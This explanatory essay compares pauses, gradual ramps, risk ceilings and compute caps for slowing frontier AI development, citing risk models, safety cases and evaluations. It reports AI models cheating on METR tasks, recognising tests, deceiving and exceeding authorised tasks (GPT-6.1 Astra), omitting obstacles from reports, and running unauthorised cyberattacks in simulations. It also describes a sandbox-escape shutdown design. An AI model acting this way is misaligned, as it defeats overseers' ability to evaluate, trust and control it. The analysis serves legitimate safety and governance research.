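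| Plan | Safety research keeps 5% of compute | Safety research gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the whole climb | 47% | 16% |
| Stop for a year, then climb at the full-speed pace | 40% | 15% |

Gan assumed the 40%, so the stop's seven-point advantage in the left-hand column is not independent evidence. In the right-hand column, the ramp plan gives safety research 25% of compute throughout, while the stop plan gives it 55% during the stop and 5% afterwards. The 15% is lower than the 20% in the earlier table mainly because the company does not use its extra compute to catch up after the stop. For a one-year delay, the model gives almost no reason to prefer either plan if both devote plenty of compute to safety.

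The risk ceiling's poor result is surprising because the AI Futures Project prefers this option. In the simulation, the ceiling has no effect until month 13. The company then slows just enough to stay at the maximum permitted hazard and spends many more months at that level. At half the fitted productivity, the same ceiling delays a milestone by up to 25 months, and at a quarter by up to 52. The ceiling limits the hazard in each month, but the total risk still builds up. Under rules on compute shares, the schedule is predictable but the monthly hazard varies.

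A company could meet the same ceiling more safely with learn-then-replay, which has a total risk of 2% at the fitted productivity. The added risk therefore comes more from slowing down at the last minute than from the ceiling. The simulation also leaves out the incentive that a ceiling gives companies to choose safer designs.

Another problem with the comparison is that Gan fitted the early pause to the project's 40% estimate, which was for a risk ceiling. His simulated ceiling then left a risk of 65%, which contradicts the most important number in his model. Either the project was too optimistic about ceilings, or the simulation leaves out much of what would make one work.

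The rankings also depend on assumptions about safety research. Gan tried ten versions of the model, including ones where research improves with capability or danger continues after the climb. Compute shares lowered the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranged from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74, the largest reduction under any rule. The ceiling did best when safety research became more productive as total compute grew, because research done later then achieved more.

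### How far to trust the results

The model's main inputs are the rough judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, which described itself as highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan likewise presents his numbers as the implications of an example, not as estimates. Doubling the full-speed climb to 36 months changes some of them only moderately. For instance, the minimum productivity needed to meet both the ceiling and the deadline falls from 57% to 50% of the fitted value. But customers' loss from learn-then-replay over five years rises from 13% to 43%.

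Other forecasters put the danger much lower than 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 75%, because they don't assume that companies go through a takeoff at full speed. A forecaster might give a low overall figure partly because they doubt such a takeoff will happen.

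When he reran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the minimum productivity stayed at 57% because he tightened the ceiling in proportion to the risk. With the original ceiling and a full-speed risk of 25%, the minimum learning time would drop from 17.2 months to about 10.5. People who consider the danger smaller should therefore expect the same limit on risk to require less delay.

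The assumption about step hazard matters more for the choice between a ramp and a stop. Gan assumes that this hazard rises in proportion to speed, so its total does not depend on how quickly developers increase capability. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that bringing risky experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged in the simple case, but that speeding them up increases it if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

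For example, suppose the monthly step hazard rises with the square of the pace. A developer that goes half as fast then has a quarter of the hazard per month for twice as many months, which halves the total. A relationship like this is plausible if evaluators with three months to examine an AI model find problems they would miss in four days. This reduction in total hazard is also the main reason for taking small, evaluated steps. Because the risk model omits this benefit, it probably underrates careful ramps compared with a stop followed by a sprint.

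The model also treats safety knowledge as always genuine, so it leaves out the convincing but mistaken results that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Gan assumes that companies obey and that regulators can measure the hazard. Gan also represents the foreign rival only as a fixed limit on delay, so the rival cannot respond by slowing down, speeding up or stealing an AI model.

### Setting a speed without knowing what companies learn

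A regulator may know less about a technology than the company developing it. The company learns both by building more powerful versions and by watching existing ones over time, and it may keep what it learns to itself. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) conclude that the rule that would protect society best in this situation is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may advance in a given period.

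This rule provably gives the best possible guarantee in the worst case, however the company learns and whatever it wants. It is the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would not later want to abandon it. The reason for restraint is that a powerful technology may be impossible to take back. Moving slowly lets society learn from each advance and still stop later if the evidence turns out badly.

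This is a stronger theoretical argument for a ramp than any in Gan's model, where the regulator is uncertain about how productive safety research is. But the theorem supports setting a speed limit, and a full stop is a speed limit of zero. The best speed still depends on how dangerous the next advance might be.

*Technology Speed Limits* also argues that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Shortly after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, which weakens the claim about harm. The point about learning is more persuasive, although the absence of disaster at low capability is little evidence that it will be safe to keep going.

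### When companies compete

The frontier has several companies, each with reasons to go faster than the others would like, so it is unrealistic to assume a single obedient one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that influence how companies divide their resources between speed and safety.

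Gan's companion paper quantifies this problem with a model in which three companies choose how much compute to use for capability research. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss, so it takes account of only a third of the hazard its speed creates.

Under these assumptions, racing companies finish the climb in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that set the pace to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the climb to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. A 51-month stop followed by an 18-month climb would also take 69 months and, by the formula for the pause, would leave a risk of about 4%. So even over almost six years, the difference in risk between a ramp and a stop remains small, and both are far safer than the race.

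Gan set the importance of the prize to make racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so the speed of the race is another input. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The companies still race much faster than their joint interest would justify, but there is less danger to remove.

A company that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their capability research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. This supports the complaint of both OpenAI and Anthropic that unilateral restraint has limited value, but not the view that it is useless.

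Publishing research could reduce the pressure to race. If every company immediately shared its capability findings, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Plan A relies partly on this. Gan notes that real companies would delay publication or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

Rules that promote safety without limiting speed may reduce risk less than they appear to. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. It does not limit the pace of development. Gan considers what would happen if such measures led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The companies would respond by increasing capability research from 50%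 to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

That response is probably exaggerated. It would leave the companies with no compute for customers, and the model leaves out the service revenue they would lose. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would have to keep serving customers and could not speed up as much.

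## Can evaluations show that the next step is safe?

Gan's comparison assumes that a regulator can measure how dangerous a model is. Evaluators must do this before every step of a ramp. A stop lets them put it off until governments need the result to decide whether to let capability rise again.

Carlsmith describes a developer as having a "safety range", the highest level of capability that it can develop or use safely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this framework. Safety research raises this level, while capability research raises the capability frontier. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range, so evaluators have to estimate where both are and where they will be next. These estimates are of little use if nobody can stop a developer that is about to leave the range.

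### The argument for small steps

Supporters of small steps expect a new model to behave much like a slightly weaker one they have already studied. If the new model is dangerous, the previous one should have shown a milder or rarer form of the problem while still too weak to do irreparable harm.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show what such a warning might look like. The institute put OpenAI's models into simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on). According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the institute cautioned that the models might have behaved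 differently because they knew they were in a simulation. Still, the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a reason to worry before GPT-6 Astra existed.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) formalizes the conditions needed for a warning to come in time. The safety device it studies is an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. Developers keep the AI in a deliberately weak inner sandbox, with an off switch just outside, and surround both with a much stronger outer sandbox. If the AI becomes worryingly capable, it should break out of the inner sandbox and switch itself off before it can break out of the outer one.

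Conitzer describes each model by a vector, a list of how strong it is at each ability. He assumes that for every dangerous vector *c* there is a lower vector *a* for which four things hold:

- **(a)** Any model with at least the abilities in *a* can escape the inner sandbox.
- **(b)** Developers at some point try a model *b*, with *a* < *b* < *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
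- **(c)** That model does escape at once and press the switch.
- **(d)** Developers then stop building stronger models.

They therefore never build a model with the abilities in *c*, because they would have had to test *b* first and would have stopped when *b* switched itself off.

The same reasoning applies to a ramp if we replace the off switch with any other warning sign. Suppose that, on a single scale of capability, the warning sign appears just above 60 and real danger begins at 70. If developers never move more than five points at a time, at least one model they test must land between those two points. If they move 15 points at a time, they could go from 58 to 73 and miss the warning. Nobody knows these two numbers in advance, which is a good reason to keep steps small. Evaluators could also choose a more sensitive warning sign, which would widen the gap but cause more false alarms.

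Small steps on an overall index are not enough, however, because assumption (b) applies to every ability in the list. An index that averages ten abilities could rise by two points because one ability went up by 20 points and the others didn't change.

The assumption also requires evaluators to finish testing. A model might fail at a dangerous task in the first week and succeed in the tenth, after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends tests that a model either solves right away or never solves. Such tests would be hard to design for AI research, because the most worrying projects take a long time.

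*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the company's early safety policy, describes a rule that limits the size of each step between tests. OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, which means about seven rounds of tests over a hundredfold increase. Whether that is often enough depends on how smoothly abilities improve. In the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant thought it historically rare for a new design to suddenly work far better with much less compute than the frontier uses, but would worry more if much more effort were going into finding such designs. Automated AI research could supply that effort, unless the ramp also restrains it.

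### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe enough, long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it, and notes that a safety case can inform a company's decisions about using the model internally. A controlled ramp needs this wider version because it has to cover internal use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers externally deployed models, but covers internal ones only in some cases.

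A safety case starts with a specific claim. For example, a developer might claim that letting its researchers use a new model for three months has less than a certain probability of causing a catastrophe. The developer then has to support that claim with evidence. It could argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that the safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try.

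Evaluators can test fairly directly whether a model can do something dangerous by asking it to try in a safe setting. METR (2026) concentrated on capability when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it thought that limited capability did more than alignment to prevent catastrophic loss of control of current models. It expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

But each step up a ramp makes it harder to argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Since the developer of such a model can't claim that it is unable to hack, the developer has to show that its safeguards work against a capable attacker or that the model won't attack. With a top-expert-dominating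 AI, it would have to show this for almost every kind of harm. So the evidence for safety gets weaker as the steps get more dangerous.

The announcement also shows that a fairly narrow judgement can take several weeks. OpenAI said in early August that Astra might reach this "Critical" level, but needed more evidence before deciding that it did. In the earlier example of a full-speed climb, the last step takes only four days.

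A good safety case also has to include a plan for what the developer will do if the case turns out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project wants plans for situations such as catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. It suggests giving a particular person the authority to withdraw a model, so that assessors can be confident the company will act on the plan.

### Who would judge it?

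*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority, while the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling would rely on outside assessors. Either group would need enough time and access to check the evidence, and the power to refuse the next step.

Existing and proposed arrangements fall short of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a ramp, a developer should have to wait until the evaluation is finished, even if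 the evaluator misses its deadline. Otherwise a company could avoid evaluation by releasing models faster than the evaluator can test them.

Outside evaluators also depend on the company for permission to publish. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it came out. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

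OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors and set out protocols for handling disputes and conflicts of interest. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models if an evaluation requires them. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this.

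This is an improvement, since METR had written in June that evaluators need deep access to internal systems to tell whether a model is well behaved or only appears to be. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and public reports don't give them the power to block the next step. Under a ramp, a company would have to stop if its assessors objected, even if it disagreed with them.

### When models outgrow the tests

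The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and the best models had reached 16 hours by the spring of 2026.

Longer tasks take a lot of human work to prepare. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 160 hours each and had three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work. By the time the results were ready, these tasks might also be too easy to measure what the models can do.

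With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a second problem. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
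| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The first would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, so a regulator could conclude that the frontier had not moved. The last is about 24 times as long, or more than four and a half doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. A regulator who wanted to permit one doubling at a time could not tell whether the horizon had doubled several times or not at all.

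METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. That conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on the new model being roughly what people expected, and evaluations matter most when a model differs from what people expected.

Predicting the next model is harder still. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the trend, then projected an upper bound on performance over the next six months. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that the model was not especially likely to hide its abilities. If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months, but if automated AI research shortens the doubling time to two months, they grow eightfold. Regulators would most want a projection when the feedback loop speeds up, but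 that is when projections from past progress are least reliable.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, has said that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. Conditional pauses depend on capability thresholds, so they do little if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed one.

### Models that recognise tests

Alignment is harder to measure than capability because a model may behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. The company combines fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) adds that results from these agents depend on their methods, access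 and resources, and don't show how often a problem would occur in real work.

Models increasingly recognise tests, and a test that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although we might expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained helpful for comparing models. They are less helpful for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough, because that requires knowing how often it will misbehave.

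OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and that monitoring its written reasoning was less reliable in some tests. Zvi argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so a new model with the same alignment scores as the old one is probably less safe. That may be too pessimistic given OpenAI's comparison with real use, but under a ramp, a regulator who approves each model because it scored as well as the last could be accepting more risk every time.

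A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that their test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability to 2.4%. If dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 30% of them, a clean result lowers the probability only to 15%, and the evaluators can't tell from the result which case they are in.

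In a related argument, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice more serious problems too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. This makes sense, but it leaves evaluators without a clear sign of success. To tell whether a model had improved or just become harder to catch, they would need other evidence, such as a record of what changed in training and why.

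### A model that failed

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first.

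Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was also less "lazy" about difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. Customers want persistent models, so developers will probably face this choice again.

This is the best evidence so far that alignment tests can stop a company from taking a step. OpenAI gave up a planned product while competing hard for customers, and no law required it to. The case is also some evidence against the idea that a slightly stronger model holds few surprises. GPT-6.1 was a minor update to a model that OpenAI had already tested and released, yet it behaved worse. Small gains in capability can come with large changes in behaviour, because the training that adds an ability can also change how a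 model pursues its tasks.

The tests also stopped only the model's release, whereas a ramp would have required the model to pass before OpenAI's own researchers used it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the cause of the deception, use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, but training a model until the warning disappears can leave the cause in place. Conitzer similarly worries that if his off switch caused a shutdown, people would respond by making the next one harder to trigger.

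GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about two months. According to the passages of OpenAI's system card that Zvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It was also the first model OpenAI released externally that reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and judged that this was enough. It may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI solved the problem or decided to tolerate slightly more of it.

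### The cost of approving one step by mistake

A ramp requires many safety judgements. If a regulator divides the climb to top-expert-dominating AI into 20 steps, and each approval has an independent 1% chance of letting through a model that causes a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%. To keep the total below 5%, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 400. Nobody can currently estimate risks that precisely. With 40 steps, the risk per step would have to be half as large to keep the total the same, so smaller steps help only if they make each mistake less likely or less serious.

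Refusing a safe model does much less harm than approving a dangerous one. If evaluators wrongly refused a safe model 10% of the time, and each refusal caused a three-month delay, they would add about seven months to a five-year ramp of 20 steps. This is a strong reason to refuse in doubtful cases, although companies would lose revenue during the delays and would press evaluators to approve.

One reader of *AI 2040* based much of his case for Plan S on this difficulty. Under Plan A, governments must keep making fine judgements about what is safe while companies and investors expect the next model. He thought that writing regulations to distinguish good safety cases from bad ones was an unsolved problem, and that Plan A made sense only if government was surprisingly good. Another reader doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best available safety techniques every time, for years.

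The planner who favours Plan A agrees that developers are more likely to scale too fast by mistake under that plan, but replies that restarting after any stop requires the same skill at avoiding this mistake.

This reply works only against a temporary stop, because under a permanent one nobody ever has to approve a stronger model. For a temporary stop, much depends on whether evaluators can learn the skill while capability is frozen. They could practise on existing models. For example, researchers could train hidden faults into some of them and see whether evaluators who don't know about the faults reject the safety case. That would expose incompetent evaluators and weak methods at little risk, and governments could do it before either kind of restraint begins.

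Testing existing models during a full stop would not show whether the same methods work on a model that is better at recognising tests. Evaluators on a ramp would get some experience of that, because they could see which of their predictions about each new model were wrong. But they would learn mainly from mistakes that were visible and survivable. An evaluator who has approved ten models without an accident may be skilled, or the models may not yet have been capable of causing one.

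A regulator that doubts its own evaluators could start the ramp with long waits and a low threshold for refusal, then relax both if the evaluators' predictions prove accurate. It could also begin with a stop and permit the first step only once the evaluators can reliably find planted faults. If the evaluators never became good enough, the ramp would slow almost to a stop under the first rule, and the stop would continue under the second.

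## At what capability level should the delay be spent?

If one country restrains its AI companies and others don't, it may have only about a year before a rival catches up, and even an international agreement may not last. Developers could spend a limited delay waiting at today's capability level, waiting at a higher one, or advancing more slowly throughout. All three could end on the same date, but they give researchers different models to study and expose the world to different dangers.

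### Time in the critical window

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that pauses do not maximise the time people get at the capability levels that matter, which the essay calls the critical window. Models in this window are close enough to the dangerous ones that preparation achieves the most, but they are not yet very dangerous themselves. Researchers studying misalignment can run the most relevant experiments and get the most help from AI during this window.

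A short pause before the window adds no time inside it. Suppose developers would cross the window in three months, and a government pauses training for six months well before they reach it. They arrive six months late and still cross it in three months. They may cross it faster, because chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime. This is felipecalerof's main objection to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. A slowdown adds useful time only if it continues while developers are crossing the window.

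Nobody knows exactly where the window begins, and it can move. After long enough at one level, researchers run out of useful things to learn there and need a somewhat stronger model. The essay therefore recommends restrictions that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. For catastrophic risks, it proposes three layers:

1. **A cap on research compute.** Each company may use only a set amount for research and development in a year, including training.
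2. **A progressive tax below the cap.** Small companies pay nothing, and the rate rises as a company approaches the cap.
3. **A cap on each training run.** This stops a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous model.

The cap on research compute slows algorithmic progress the most. By one estimate, which covers one company in one year, final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, and most new ideas come from the rest. A regulator could raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research. To slow job losses, felipecalerof more tentatively suggests a separate tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability, though companies could avoid the tax by running open models themselves.

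A company could evade the caps by splitting into several firms or by labelling research as customer service. The caps would also restrain the leaders most, so more companies might reach the critical window at about the same time. As felipecalerof acknowledges, staying in the window without doing useful work could also leave people worse off, because thieves would have longer to steal the models.

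### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's risk model weighs the benefit of waiting at each level against its danger. If developers pause briefly and then continue exactly as before, each month of the pause reduces the cumulative hazard by about:

*m* × *A* − *w*

*A* is the hazard remaining in the climb, *m* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *w* is the monthly hazard of operating the current model. At the Automated Coder level, *Am* − *w* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117.

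The value of waiting falls as capability rises. With ordinary safety research, it reaches zero at about month 16 of the 18-month climb, when developers are roughly 60% of the way up the capability range. After that, the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the climb is left to protect, that waiting does more harm than good. If the company moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, waiting remains worthwhile until about 70% of the way up.

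### One year, spent four ways

Suppose a regulator can delay the end of this climb by 12 months. At full speed, developers spend 15.1 months in the lower half of the capability range and 2.9 months in the upper half, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows four ways to use the extra year. The risks in the first two rows were given earlier for a stop and a ramp, and the others follow from Gan's equations.

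| How developers spend the year | Time moving through the upper half | Risk if safety research keeps 5% of compute | Risk if safety research gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the Automated Coder | 2.9 months | 40% | 15% |
| Cut capability research to a constant, lower share | 3.8 months | 47% | 16% |
| Wait at the midpoint | 2.9 months | 67% | 51% |
| Slow only the upper half | 14.9 months | 86% | 66% |

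In the right-hand column, safety research gets 25% of compute in any row where capability research has a constant share. In the other rows, it gets whatever capability research gives up during the delay.

With a constant compute share, about 11 of the 12 extra months go to the lower half of the capability range. A regulator who wanted more time near the top would have to keep lowering the share as models improved.

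Slowing only the upper half of the capability range gives by far the most time with the most capable models, but it is the worst plan for total risk. With little safety research, it is even worse than no delay. Climbing to the midpoint at full speed already carries a 29% risk of catastrophe, which later discoveries cannot reduce. Developers then operate very dangerous models for an extra year without the knowledge that an earlier pause would have provided.

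These results seriously challenge felipecalerof's argument, but they depend on Gan's assumptions that research on weak models is as useful as research on strong ones and that evaluators gain nothing from more time with each model.

### When a later pause is better

Gan relaxed the assumptions about research and compared 12-month pauses that start at different times. During each pause, developers use the freed compute for safety research, then resume the full-speed path. A later pause is better only if the extra protection it provides as capability continues to rise outweighs the protection lost by waiting plus any added danger during the pause itself.

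Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn loses its value over the climb, the best time to start the pause is month 2, but waiting until then barely lowers the risk. With both changes, the best start is month 9, and the risk is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

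By month 9, half the climb's time has passed, but developers have covered less than a fifth of the capability range. If the full-speed climb takes 36 months, the best time to start the pause under the same assumptions is month 26, about a quarter of the way through the range. So even when conditions favour waiting, these results support pausing fairly early in the capability range. They don't rule out pausing later, since nobody knows whether tripling is a realistic improvement, and work on today's models could be almost useless for much stronger ones.

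A risk ceiling makes a pause harder to time, because the pause must begin before the hazard first exceeds the ceiling and last long enough to keep the hazard below it for the rest of the climb. In the full-speed climb, the hazard exceeds Gan's ceiling from month 13. A pause at month 14 could still lower the total risk, but the regulator would already have broken its promise.

When later research is more productive but knowledge fades, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard within the original ceiling. An immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. With a ceiling about three times as high, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers learn too little of lasting value, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. Few regulators could hit that window of just over two months, during which developers would move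 from about 38% to 58% of the way up the capability range.

### Hurry to AGI, then pause?

By contrast, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends in many cases moving quickly until a system is capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

His model assumes that safety progress is moderate before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, which produces a "safety windfall". Progress is very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, long enough to gain most of the windfall. If decision-makers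 can also choose how quickly AGI arrives, reaching it sooner is often better in the model.

This conclusion depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. In his simplest calculation, launching it immediately increases that average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations would consider extinction a much greater loss and would usually accept a longer delay.

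His model also assumes that the AI catastrophe would happen at deployment, so people face only the background risk of death while developers hold the finished system back. Bostrom finds that doubling that background risk, from one in 40 a year to one in 20, makes the best pause only modestly shorter. Gan's equations put the risk of operating a top-expert-dominating AI after a full-speed climb at over 40% in the first month. Bostrom's strategy could work well if people can safely contain the system while they study it, but otherwise the pause comes too late.

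In another version, developers test the system each time safety work cuts its risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four tests in five, so the tests catch very dangerous systems much more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. The tests still improve the expected outcome, because developers can deploy early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. This supports felipecalerof's preference for restraint that responds to evidence, although companies might not keep waiting after a failed test.

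### A hold near the top

The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing at about the Automated Coder level and, under Plan A, hold capability near the top-expert level for years. Starting earlier would mainly delay the Automated Coder and add less time to the progress after it. An earlier start could still be worthwhile if American companies used the time to improve their security, which is far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing their models. The United States might then have a larger lead at superhuman levels than if it had raced ahead and had its models stolen.

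Gan models the climb in AI capability only up to the top-expert level and counts no danger after that. His pause calculations therefore give almost no value to research done just below that level, even though it could protect people from the superintelligence that comes next. Delaying late in the climb is more valuable in versions where danger continues afterward, which is the situation Plan A is designed for.

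Plan A also allows about five years of safety research before the hold, which makes a great difference. Under Gan's equations, a five-year hold at the top-expert level carries a risk of about 0.5% if safety research gets a quarter of compute throughout. But if research is half as productive as he assumes, the risk rises to about 46%. The same hold at the midpoint, after the same amount of research, would carry a risk of about 4%. The comparison shows how much a hold near the top depends on safety research going well. Guarded data centres should lower all of these figures, which come from a scenario without them. Kokotajlo himself gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours.

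### If nobody knows where danger begins

A regulator will not have a hazard curve to consult. Suppose that on a capability scale from 0 to 100, serious danger is equally likely to begin anywhere between 40 and 100. Suppose also that the value of research time equals the capability level at which the hold is set, but falls to zero if that level is above the danger point. A hold at 90 has a one-in-six chance of being low enough, so its expected value is 15. The best level is 50, well below the average estimate of 70 for where danger begins. A hold there has a five-in-six chance of being low enough and an expected value of about 42.

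If the value of research time instead rises with the square of capability, the best level is about 67, still slightly below the average estimate. A steeper rise could push the best level higher. But this example treats crossing the danger point only as a waste of the delay. Including the harm from a catastrophe would lower the best level.

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) responds to people who would wait until AI reaches human level because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and will help with safety research once it gets there. He argues that human-level AI will be so economically valuable that stopping there would be harder than stopping now. A government that plans to stop later is therefore relying on its successors to resist a much stronger economic incentive to continue.

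They might also have little time to act. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to go from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than four. If the transition takes a year, six months of negotiation could use up half the range in which people hoped to stop.

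Stopping early would delay the benefits of stronger AI, but it need not stop economic progress. In Tom Reed's summary of a podcast interview, the guest says society could spend years learning to use current models better even if companies trained no new ones. The harder objection is that researchers might learn too little from current models. Pausing near human level would only partly solve that problem, because experiments on any weaker model can only approximate superintelligence.

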